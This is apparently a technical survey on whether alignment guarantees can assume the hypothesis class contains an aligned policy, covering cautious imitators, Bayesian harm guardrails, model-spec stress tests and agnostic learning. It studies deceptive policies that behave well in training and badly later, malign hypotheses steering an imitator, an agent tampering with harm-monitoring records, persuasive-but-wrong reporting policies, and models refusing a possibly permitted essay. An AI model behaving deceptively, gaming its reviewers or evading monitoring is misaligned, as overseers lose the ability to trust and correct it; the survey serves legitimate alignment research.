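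Both parts of the result require π_d to be in Π. The safety inequality requires it because the lowest probability assigned by any policy in a set need not be a lower bound for a policy outside the set. The query bound requires it because the proof uses the fact that the leading models together give any sequence of events at least w(π_d) times its true probability. Later steps divide by w(π_d), so the bound is infinite if w(π_d) is zero.

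Suppose that the trusted demonstrator at the company declines irreversible requests, but that every model in Π describes someone who follows a single pair of limits and slips 1% of the time. After enough queries, the plausible models have nearly the same limits, and all of them predict that the demonstrator will carry out a cheap request that touches few files. When such a request would delete the only copy of a contract, each model assigns probability 0.99 to carrying it out and 0.01 to declining. Querying protects against disagreement between the models, but here they agree, and these probabilities add up to 1. The imitator therefore does not ask, and it almost always deletes the contract, although the demonstrator would have declined the request.

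Including every policy that a computer program can carry out might make the assumption safe, but it can also make the query bound enormous. There are only countably many programs, and Cohen and colleagues suggest prior weights proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A demonstrator whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long then has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and since α must be smaller still, the query bound exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰. Starting with many consecutive queries can raise the demonstrator's weight quickly if most models make clearly different predictions, but not if they differ only in rare situations. Cohen and colleagues concede that in many contexts no model will match the demonstrator exactly. They find it plausible that the imitator would remain safe if the closest model makes the bad events unlikely, but they do not prove it.

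### Bounding the probability of harm

An imitator can do only what its demonstrator would do. A guardrail is less restrictive, because it lets an agent with any policy propose actions and blocks only those that seem too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) base such a guardrail on a list of theories about the world. Each theory i gives the probability of the observations and the probability g_i(x) that a proposed action x causes harm. They assume that one of the theories, i*, is true. The guardrail should block x if g_i*(x) exceeds some limit, but nobody knows which theory is true.

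If the observations D are independent draws from one distribution, there is a short argument for a safe estimate. Let P(i|D) be the weight of theory i after the data, and let j be the theory for which P(i|D) g_i(x) is largest, which makes it both plausible and pessimistic. If the true theory had a positive prior weight and no two theories are identical, then after enough data it has the largest weight of all, and so

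P(i*|D) g_j(x) ≥ P(j|D) g_j(x) ≥ P(i*|D) g_i*(x).

The first inequality holds because i* has the largest weight, and the second because of how the guardrail chose j. Dividing by P(i*|D) gives g_j(x) ≥ g_i*(x), so the pessimistic theory does not understate the danger. The argument does not establish how much data is enough.

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so in practice they are not independent draws. For this case Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of plausible set as the imitator, again with a share α. They first show that the quantity 1/P(i*|D) does not rise on average as data arrive. A classical result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance that such a quantity ever reaches a given multiple of its starting value. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δP(i*), where P(i*) is its prior weight. If α is smaller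 than δP(i*), the true theory then always stays in the plausible set, and

g_i*(x) ≤ max g_i(x)

for every action at every time, where the maximum runs over the plausible set. The assumption enters with the starting value, 1/P(i*), which is finite only if the true theory has prior weight.

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when the true theory has no prior weight. The coin is fair, but the two theories with prior weight put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the log odds follow a random walk, and each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. Suppose that heads means harm. However much data accumulates, the first theory's weight will again drop below α, leaving only the second in the plausible set, and the guardrail will then put the risk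 at 40% when it is 50%.

The true theory must also contain the right notion of harm. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, another describes when the monitoring system records it, and they otherwise make the same predictions. As long as the monitoring works, no data can favour either theory. A small enough α keeps both plausible, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harmful. If only the second theory is on the list, tampering may appear harmless.

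In an experiment, Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. A hidden string of ten bits determined the average reward of each action, and any reward above a threshold destroyed the agent, so the most rewarding actions tended to be the most dangerous. The theories included all 1,024 possible strings, with equal prior weight. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. The theorem applies with δ = 0.01 only if α is below about 0.00001. The guarantee therefore seems to require giving up most of the agent's usefulness, even in a small problem where the true theory is certain to be among those considered.

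### Choosing among sampled responses

A system can also generate several responses and select an acceptable one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when a system can learn to make this selection from examples. A reward function labels every response to every prompt as good or bad. They assume that the true reward function, which is unknown, belongs to a class R, and that for almost every prompt, a fixed reference policy, such as a pretrained language model, produces a good response with probability at least c. The learner sees prompts with k sampled responses each, all correctly labelled. For a new prompt with k unlabelled responses, it must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

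The selection is learnable if and only if what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension of R is finite. Given d pairs of responses, each pair belonging to some prompt, there are 2^d ways to mark one response in each pair as the winner. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which we can choose the pairs so that, for each of these markings, R contains a reward function that labels every winner good and every loser bad.

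The learning method first trains a comparator to pick the good response from a pair with one good and one bad. It then runs a tournament among the k candidates and returns one with the most wins. If the comparator makes no mistakes on such pairs and there are b bad candidates, every good candidate wins at least b times and every bad one at most b − 1 times, so the winner is good. For c = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, 19 candidates are enough to include a good one with sufficient probability. They form 171 pairs, and the proof requires the comparator to fail on at most about 0.015% of random pairs. Training the comparator relies on the assumption that the true reward is in R, because the bound on its errors holds only if some reward function in R explains all the labels.

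The characterization therefore covers only the realizable case, and the alignment dimension can be misleading outside it. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses, one short and one long, and that every reward function in R accepts the short one but may accept or reject the long one. The alignment dimension is then zero, and a learner needs no data because it can return the short response whenever that one is among the candidates and the long one otherwise. But if the true reward function lies outside R and accepts only the long responses, and the reference policy produces both kinds equally often, this rule picks a bad response almost every time. The rule uses no labelled examples, which would quickly reveal the problem.

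## Whether the assumption can be justified

A guarantee that training produces an aligned policy needs four premises:

1. Some policy meets the standard of alignment.
2. The policy class Π contains such a policy.
3. The training procedure reaches it.
4. The training data distinguish it from policies that only look aligned.

Realizability covers at most two premises, that some policy meets the standard and that the hypothesis class can represent it. Each premise needs its own defence, because an argument for one often doesn't support another. For example, showing that a network can represent almost any function doesn't help if no function meets the standard.

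### Whether an aligned policy exists

The most natural evidence that aligned policies exist is that some people behave well. If an experienced clerk at the company decides 99% of requests correctly, then some rule has a loss of 1%, and a threshold of 2% is achievable. This argument works only if the clerk sees what the assistant sees. If the clerk also knows which files belong to a lawsuit, the clerk's record shows only that a policy with more information could meet the threshold. The company can test this by giving the clerk only the assistant's three observations. The argument is also limited to situations that people have handled well. Human conduct is weak evidence about a policy that works in ten thousand offices at once, because no person has done that.

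The company can also make it more likely that an aligned policy exists by choosing a lenient error threshold τ. At τ = 100%, every policy is aligned. But even at 2%, an assistant that handles a million requests a year can get 20,000 wrong and still count as aligned, so this defence works only if the company can tolerate the errors that the threshold permits.

For policies that govern a society, Berdoz and Wattenhofer derive existence from the accuracy of a model that forecasts the effects of each action. In terms of utilities, their condition is

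KL(p, p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

for every state and action. Here p is the true distribution of the next state, p̂ is the model's forecast, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and ΔU is the range of people's utilities. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a utility range of 1, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.000001 / 8, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. Every forecast probability must then be within about 0.000025 of the truth. Detecting a divergence that small takes on the order of a billion observations of the same action in the same state, which no society will ever supply. If γ rises to 0.99, so that the distant future counts for more, the limit shrinks by another factor of a million.

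A near-optimal policy may still be possible when the model misses this target, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Berdoz and Wattenhofer construct one planner, which simulates possible futures with the model and takes the action with the highest estimated welfare. They bound its loss by assuming that the model's errors do as much damage as they can, but many errors do none. Suppose one action always leads to a state with utility 1 and another always leads to a state with utility 0, but the model gives the better state a probability of 60% after the first action and 40% after the second. The divergence is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, which is some 400 million times the limit. Yet with enough simulated futures the planner almost always picks the better action, because the model still ranks the two correctly.

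The theorem therefore gives little evidence about whether an aligned policy exists. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that nobody can measure the model's accuracy exactly without knowing the true distribution, and they doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions.

### Evidence from published specifications

Requirements can also conflict, and there is recent evidence that they do in the documents AI companies write to specify how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts using requests that set two values against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values. Language models wrote a request for each pair, along with variants in which the user clearly favours one of the two values. More than 410,000 requests remained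 after filtering. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, without any caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. An automated procedure scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the standard deviation of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 sufficiently distinct requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

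Models can disagree even when the rules don't conflict, so Zhang and colleagues also checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and an answer failed if at least two rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
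|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

OpenAI's rules conflict on some of the requests where all five answers failed. OpenAI asked its models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. If a request for risky information could plausibly come from a legitimate researcher, the model breaks one of these rules whether it answers or refuses.

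However, five failures do not prove that every possible answer would fail. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between this instruction and the requirement to be factually accurate. But they also point to a similar example in the specification, about a tobacco company, in which the model should do what the user asks. If writing the essay would have complied with the specification, an acceptable answer existed and training had failed to produce it.

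The same results also offer some support for the assumption that an aligned policy exists. On 98.9% of the random requests, at least one of the five answers passed. A policy that gave a passing answer whenever one of the five passed would fail on at most 1.1% of these deliberately difficult requests. This figure depends heavily on the judges, who agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. On the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. So a policy that meets a modest threshold could exist under one reading of the specification but may not exist under another.

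Agreeing on a single reading has a cost of its own. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must approximately agree on M objectives. In the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits, where ε is the disagreement they tolerate, so doubling the number of agents quadruples the bound. Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode all human values and that people should settle on a small set of objectives. The bound concerns the cost of agreeing on a standard and leaves open whether a policy could meet it. Still, a shorter list of requirements also makes it more likely that some policy meets them all.

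### Whether the class can represent it

The case for representation relies on the expressive power of large neural networks. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite theorems that support the conjecture that sufficiently large networks can approximate a broad class of functions as closely as desired. They add that no theorem covers all modern architectures and that the approximation becomes perfect only in the limit of infinite size. Every real network therefore has some approximation error. They argue that this error, together with the estimation and optimization errors, means a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective exactly.

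That objection is strong against a standard that demands the exact optimum, but the company has set a threshold. If the ideal rule errs on 1% of requests and the threshold is 2%, an approximation error of 0.3 percentage points raises the total to 1.3%, which is still acceptable. Expressive power also has limits that no threshold on the approximation error can remove, because a larger network cannot reconcile conflicting requirements or recover information missing from its input.

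Representation is harder to defend when the class consists of models of the world or of other agents. The proofs for the cautious imitator and the guardrail require the class to contain the true demonstrator and the true theory, respectively, rather than just a close approximation.

### Learners that model each other

Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play a game, and each tries to learn the other's strategy, assuming it belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against all of H may lie outside H, like the adaptive strategy in the coin-matching game. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that if Alice's strategy is in H and Bob plays such a strategy from outside H, Alice's assumption about Bob is false.

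In a version of the coin game with two learners, Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each believes that the other always shows heads or always shows tails. In the first round, both show heads. Alice concludes that Bob always shows heads, so she shows heads again. Bob concludes the same about Alice and switches to tails. Both of Alice's hypotheses gave this switch probability zero, so updating on it with Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Bob's strategy depends on what he has observed, so it was not in H.

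Adding Bob's strategy to H only postpones the problem. A good response to the larger class must account for more patterns, and the strategy that does this may be missing from that class. Including every strategy that a computer program can carry out doesn't solve the problem either, because a learner that weighs all these programs by Bayes' rule is not computable, so it falls outside the class. A player's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give the opponent's actual strategy a positive probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class of strategies that contains its own learners.

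Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein offered a solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They let programs in the class query an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether some program, which may also use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. If the oracle always gave a fixed answer, a program could ask about its own output and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the given number. For example, a program might ask whether it outputs 1 with a probability above ½, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

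Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that the best policy for a Bayesian learner over the environments in this class is itself a program that uses the oracle. The class therefore includes environments in which other such learners act, and each learner's beliefs have a grain of truth. The extended version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), covers larger sets of actions and observations and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to agents that model a whole universe, including themselves. The hypotheses are programs that can query an oracle about the agent's own predictions, and the paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

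Reflective oracles show that equally capable learners can include each other in their beliefs without contradiction. They do not provide a learner that anyone could run, because the oracles are only limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but the program never indicates when the guesses have settled. This may explain why the 2025 extension describes the problem as solved, while *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a year later, still describes it as open. The first description seems right for idealized agents and the second for learners with limited computing power.

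### Agents inside the world they model

The alignment researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make the more general point that an agent inside its world cannot contain a full model of it. An agent's memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A world that consists of this memory and one more bit has 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the memory cannot have a separate state for each state of the world.

Michael Cohen, first author on the paper that gives the guarantee for the cautious imitator, thinks that imitation avoids this difficulty because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski replies that this is still unrealistic. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different settings each, the learner would have to consider 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses to be sure of including an exact copy.

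These arguments do not rule out an aligned policy in Π, because a policy can act well without a full model of the world. The assistant with two pairs of limits has no model of the company, yet it meets the 2% threshold. The grain of truth problem is therefore a greater threat to guarantees that need a true model than to proxy-boosting, which needs only a good policy. This difference matters less when good behaviour depends on predicting equally capable agents, such as an attacker who studies the assistant for weaknesses. Another approach to the problem is to use robust bandits, whose hypotheses describe only part of the environment.

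### Whether training reaches it

The best argument that training can reach an aligned policy is practical experience. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, often finds good solutions even where no theorem guarantees that it will. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present their learning oracle as a formalization of this experience. But the oracle must come close to the lowest expected loss, not just the lowest training loss, even when boosting has put most of the weight on requirements that earlier policies failed. Success in ordinary training may be a poor predictor of success under those weightings. Their theorem also does not cover an oracle that occasionally fails.

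Developers can partly check this premise, because the proof requires only that each policy the oracle returns beats the thresholds by a fixed amount on the weighted average. They can estimate this margin from fresh examples without knowing whether a better policy exists.

### Policies that only look aligned

Suppose the assistant also observes the date. Its class could then include a policy that uses the two best pairs of limits until the end of the year and carries out every request after that. On all past requests this policy behaves exactly like an aligned one, so their empirical losses are equal. Maier and colleagues point out more generally that far more predictors fit a finite set of data than perform optimally beyond it. They give the example of a vision model that learned to associate insects with foliage and can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

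The sample-size guarantee for the realizable setting does not help here because it applies only to new requests from the same distribution as the sample, and next year's requests have different dates. Even if the distribution stayed the same, a sample could miss rare dangers. If a policy fails on one request in a million, a sample of 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Nayebi shows that this problem becomes unavoidable when the space of possible situations is large, and therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations most critical for safety.

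*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives several reasons to doubt that a preference for simple policies would help exclude those that behave well now and badly later, even though such policies appear to need extra instructions. If the task involves predicting people, any good model must already represent goals and planning, so a harmful policy can reuse that machinery with little added complexity. A short piece of added code might also be enough to turn a harmless model into a harmful one. Penalizing long computations is no more reliable, because a policy could spread a harmful computation over the whole time it is in use. Demski objects that nobody has an argument that simplicity works, though he does not claim to have proved that it fails.

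### The exchange between Hubinger and Kosoy

Vanessa Kosoy, who co-wrote *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, proposed training a system on environments drawn from a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds. Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, debated whether the proposal's greater weakness was realizability or the possibility of deceptive lookalikes.

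Hubinger compared two agents that plan in the same way and differ only in the utility function U they maximize. If K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, then

K(aligned agent) − K(deceptive agent) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive).

A deceptive agent can have almost any goal and still score well, because it behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. An agent that scores well without deception must have the full intended objective as its goal, which Hubinger expected to be much more complex than the goal a deceptive agent needs. For example, if the intended objective takes 1,000 bits to describe and the deceptive agent's goal takes 50, a prior that halves an agent's weight for each extra bit favours the deceptive agent by a factor of 2⁹⁵⁰.

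Kosoy replied that her objective was not complicated. She accepted that the model explains how agents become misaligned when their situation changes after training, but said that the situation does not change in her proposal. Training draws environments from the prior, and under the realizability assumption the real environment is drawn from the same prior. An agent that cannot distinguish training from deployment cannot save its bad behaviour for deployment. Hubinger thought it was probably impossible to prevent a competitive system from telling the two apart. Kosoy answered that his doubt was then about realizability.

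Hubinger and Kosoy meant different things by realizability. Hubinger took it to mean that the true model has some positive prior probability. That does not protect against a deceptive model that has a higher prior probability and behaves identically in training, at least if training selects the single most probable model, as he thought gradient descent roughly does. Kosoy explained that in worst-case theory realizability means only that the true environment is in the class, but that Bayesian guarantees also depend on its prior probability.

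Let w be the prior probability of the true environment, and let p be a policy's failure probability averaged over the prior. The true environment contributes w times the policy's failure probability there to that average, so the policy fails there with probability at most p/w. If p is one in a million and w is one in a thousand, the bound is 0.1%. If w is one in a billion, the bound is 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

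Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability as Kosoy uses the term, but he seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice. Hubinger's own sense of the word covers only representation. Kosoy's also assumes that deployment resembles training, so it includes much of the premise that data can expose lookalikes. This is a strong assumption. For the assistant that observes the date, the company would have to train it on requests that look as if they came from next year.

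### One benign hypothesis among the top N

The cautious imitator instead protects against lookalikes by acting only as far as its plausible hypotheses agree. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* considers a simple version that keeps the 100 most probable hypotheses and asks for feedback when they disagree. If one of them is benign and always at least as accurate as the others, a malign hypothesis (one that would produce catastrophic output) can block an answer by disagreeing, but it cannot determine the answer by itself.

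Demski objects that this requires an unusually strong form of realizability. The benign hypothesis must be in the top 100 and stay there, so no malign hypothesis may ever get too lucky. In a discussion with Cohen, he imagined a system that learns to imitate a woman named Sally. A benign hypothesis happens to predict her opinions about flowers, and a malign one happens to predict her opinions about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes important to her. If the malign hypothesis gives each of her next 20 choices a probability of 0.9 and the benign one gives each 0.5, the odds shift by a factor of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, in favour of the malign hypothesis. The benign one may drop out of the top 100 before flowers ever come up, and the remaining hypotheses could then agree on a catastrophic action.

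Cohen answered that the list should also include a benign hypothesis that incorporates the knowledge about butter. If a thorough search finds every reasonable combination of knowledge and intent, lucky guesses favour neither benign nor malign hypotheses, and safety again depends on the total weight of each. Demski had also objected that without realizability there may be no single best hypothesis, and the ranking can keep changing forever. Cohen replied that he meant a finite period that ends with one benign hypothesis ahead of the other benign ones. Its weight cannot have become vanishingly small during that period, so a low enough cutoff would have kept it. He accepted the objection for a fixed, finite class over infinite time, but he expected an intelligent system to invent a new hypothesis that combines the knowledge in the old ones. He conceded that a search that skips many hypotheses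 might miss the benign versions.

Training neural networks is a search of this kind, since each run produces only one hypothesis. Developers could repeat the run with different random starting points and require the resulting networks to agree. If each run independently had a 10% chance of producing a benign network as accurate as the rest, 44 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one such network. But Demski expects the outcomes to be almost entirely correlated, because the uncertainty is mainly about whether the training method is safe at all. In the extreme case where either every run succeeds or none does, 44 runs are no safer than one. Cohen regards extracting sufficiently diverse models from neural networks as a hard but possibly tractable research problem.

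## What competing with the best available policy guarantees

Developers who cannot show that Π contains an aligned policy can instead work in the agnostic setting, which compares the learned policy with the best policy in Π, however good or bad that policy is. The resulting guarantees hold whether or not Π contains an aligned policy, but they can be very weak as claims about alignment.

### The guarantee as a claim about harm

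Suppose every policy in a class has to act on each request, with a loss of 1 if the action is harmful and 0 otherwise, and even the best policy acts harmfully in 2% of cases. If a learner returns a policy whose expected loss is 0.1 percentage points higher, a million actions will include 21,000 harmful ones on average. The agnostic theorem still holds, and the learner has done well by its standard, which counts only the 1,000 harmful actions beyond the best policy's 20,000.

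For binary decisions, the data needed to get this close to the best policy is now known up to a constant factor. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner that satisfies

L(π̂) ≤ L* + C(√(L*k/m) + k/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here L* is the best-in-class loss, m is the number of examples, C is a constant, and k is the VC dimension of the class plus log(1/δ). If L* is zero, the square root vanishes and the formula gives the best possible rate for the realizable setting. Leaving C aside, an excess of 0.1 points takes about 1,000k examples when the class contains a perfect policy and about 22,000k when the best policy errs 2% of the time. The proven value of C is 700 million, so the theorem describes how the data requirement grows, not how many examples to collect.

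This learner is improper, meaning that it may return a policy outside Π. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) had shown that empirical risk minimization, like any learner confined to Π, falls short of the optimum by a factor of order √ln(1/L*). An improper learner may achieve a loss below L* on a particular problem, but no learner can guarantee this in general. For any learner, proper or improper, there are a class and a distribution with best-in-class loss L* on which, with probability at least δ, its loss exceeds L* by the same expression with a smaller constant. Developers who chose Π because its policies are easy to inspect would also lose that advantage by using an improper learner.

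The guarantee compares policies on a fixed distribution of situations. As Maier and colleagues point out, a deployed system can change the situations it encounters, for example when a recommendation system changes what its users want. The 2% may then change, and so may which policy is best. When one decision affects the next, errors can also grow with episode length.

### When the training loss picks the wrong policy

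An agnostic guarantee covers only the loss that the learner minimizes, which may differ from the one the company cares about. Suppose the true loss is the share of requests an assistant decides wrongly, and the training loss is the share of its reports that reviewers reject. Consider three policies:

| Policy | True loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 |

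Policy B usually decides correctly but writes clumsy reports, while C often decides wrongly but writes persuasive ones. If A is in the class, the learner finds it by minimizing the training loss. If A is not, the learner picks C over B. C has zero regret in training loss, so this choice satisfies the agnostic guarantee, even though C's true loss is twelve times B's.

The reviewers are equally reliable in both cases. When the class contains A, the training loss only has to be lowest for A, but without A it must rank imperfect policies correctly, even though they fail in different ways. If the training loss were within Δ of the true loss for every policy, the learner's true loss would be at most 2Δ above the best available. Here the two losses differ by 0.25 for B and 0.50 for C, which is more than enough to reverse the two policies' order.

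A larger class can therefore make the outcome worse. Adding C to a class that contains only B lowers the best training loss from 0.30 to 0.10 but raises the trained policy's true loss from 0.05 to 0.60.

### Surrogate losses

This reversal can happen with the standard losses of machine learning, even if reviewers label every training example with the right decision. The share of wrong decisions is hard to minimize directly, so developers usually minimize a smoother or convex substitute, called a surrogate loss. One example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), where z is the score the policy gives to the right decision. A negative z means the policy decides wrongly.

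Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, prove that for any convex surrogate loss and any ν > 0, there are data on which some linear rule errs on only a fraction ν of cases, while the rule that minimizes the surrogate errs on almost all of them.

Their construction needs only one observation x per request. Let the assistant carry out a request if wx is positive, where training chooses the number w. For 98% of requests, x is equally often 0.01 and −0.01, and the company wants the request carried out if x is positive. For the other 2%, x is equally often 1 and −1, and the right decision is the reverse. Any positive w therefore errs on only 2% of requests. But for w between −1 and 100, the average hinge loss is

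0.98(1 − 0.01w) + 0.02(1 + w) = 1 + 0.0102w,

which falls as w falls. It reaches its minimum of 0.9898 at w = −1, where the assistant gets 98% of requests wrong. The unusual requests are rare, but their scores change a hundred times as fast with w, so they determine its sign. Without them, any w of at least 100 would have a hinge loss of zero and decide every request correctly.

Earlier theory showed that minimizing many common surrogate losses also minimizes the error rate, but Ben-David and colleagues stress that this matters only if the class contains the ideal rule. They use a weaker condition: some policy in the class gives the right decision a score of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases. If all scores lie between −B and B, the policy that minimizes the hinge loss then errs on at most (B + 1)ν of cases.

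The guarantee holds because every error has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the minimizer's error rate is at most its average hinge loss. That average is no higher than the good policy's, which is at most (B + 1)ν because the good policy has a hinge loss of at most B + 1 on a share ν of cases and zero on the rest. With B = 2 and ν = 2%, the bound is 6%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than 3% for linear rules. This guarantee multiplies the good policy's failure rate by B + 1, whereas the agnostic guarantee only adds to it. In the example above, a score of 1 at x = 0.01 requires B = 100, and the bound exceeds 100%.

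More recent work describes what a restricted class adds to the problem. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, studies H-consistency bounds, which convert a small excess in surrogate loss into a small excess in true loss, both measured against the best policy in the class. They have the form

true excess + M_true ≤ f(surrogate excess + M_surrogate),

where f is an increasing function. Each M is a minimizability gap, the best-in-class loss minus the average loss one could achieve by picking a different member of the class for every situation.

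In the example, for each of the four values of x, some w gives zero hinge loss, but no w does so for all four. The surrogate's minimizability gap is therefore the full 0.9898. Every wrong decision has a hinge loss of at least 1, so f can return its input unchanged here. The minimizer has zero excess surrogate loss, but the bound only limits its error rate to 98.98%, close to its actual 98%.

*H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) explains that the gap is zero if the class contains the unrestricted optimum of the surrogate loss, and that it never exceeds the approximation error. For restricted classes, the gap is generally above zero, according to *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024). Zhong adds that one cannot hope to estimate the gap, so developers who minimize a surrogate cannot simply check whether the bound protects them.

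Zhong's bounds cover cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models. For such smooth losses, f grows like a square root near zero, so a total of 0.0001 on the surrogate side still allows about 0.01 on the true side, up to a constant factor. For some other losses used to choose among several options, Zhong proves that no useful bound exists in general, but that one exists under a realizability assumption.

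### Why minimizing the true loss is hard

Developers could avoid surrogates by minimizing the error rate directly, but this appears to be computationally infeasible for some very simple classes. A halfspace is a rule that compares a weighted sum of the observations with a limit. If some halfspace decides every case correctly, an algorithm can find a halfspace with as small an error rate as desired in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of observations.

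When no halfspace is perfect, the problem can become intractable. In *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, Tiegel (2022) proves that no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than guessing on every distribution. This holds even if the best halfspace's error rate shrinks towards zero as the number of observations grows, and even if the learner may return any rule.

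The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. One is estimating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Tiegel's construction hides a good policy in the data. The examples look like a bell-shaped cloud of points, but along one secret direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, and the correct decision alternates from one layer to the next. Anyone who knows the direction can write down a polynomial that is positive on one set of layers and negative on the other. This polynomial is a halfspace if each of its terms counts as an observation. Unless the lattice problems are easy, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the data from a bell-shaped cloud without layers and with random labels, if it isn't given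 the secret direction. An efficient learner that reliably beat guessing could be used to tell the two apart. So the class contains a nearly perfect policy that no efficient training procedure can be sure to find.

*From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) had already ruled out efficient learners that always come within a constant factor of the best halfspace's error rate. The proof relies on an assumption about random constraint satisfaction problems, where the goal is to find values that meet many randomly chosen conditions at once.

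When the observations follow a standard normal distribution, an efficient learner can do better and guarantee a constant multiple of the best error rate. Getting within an additive ε of the best rate still takes a long time. The known algorithm needs about M^(1/ε²) steps for M observations, up to a constant in the exponent. Ignoring that constant, ε = 0.1 requires M^100 steps. Tiegel shows that this running time is nearly unavoidable. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) show the same in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, assuming that the Learning With Errors problem, which is to distinguish slightly noisy linear equations from random ones, takes close to exponential time.

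*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the result to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Under the same kind of assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an excess error of 1/(log M)^(1/2 + c), for any constant c > 0. That target shrinks very slowly, and at a million observations 1/√(ln M) is still about 0.27.

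These are worst-case results, and gradient descent may do much better on the data developers actually have. But given these results, an agnostic theorem about efficient training must restrict the data, weaken the comparison with the best policy, or assume an oracle like the one in proxy-boosting. The same difficulty arises beyond halfspaces. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* notes that many natural problems of this kind are easy in the realizable version but intractable in the agnostic version.

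### Equal averages, unequal harm

Even a learner that minimized the true loss exactly would compare policies only by their average loss. Suppose one policy makes a €100 mistake on one request in a hundred, and another destroys records worth €1 million on one request in a million. Both lose €1 per request on average, so an agnostic learner may return either. A company using the first policy can budget for losses of about €1,000 per thousand requests. The second policy has a 63% chance of destroying the records at least once in a million requests, and a single €1 million loss could bankrupt the company.

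Agnostic bounds usually apply to losses scaled between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for €1 million, an excess loss of 0.1 percentage points is €1,000 per request, a thousand times what either policy loses on average. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 10 cents with 99% confidence would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ requests under the finite-class bound for a million policies.

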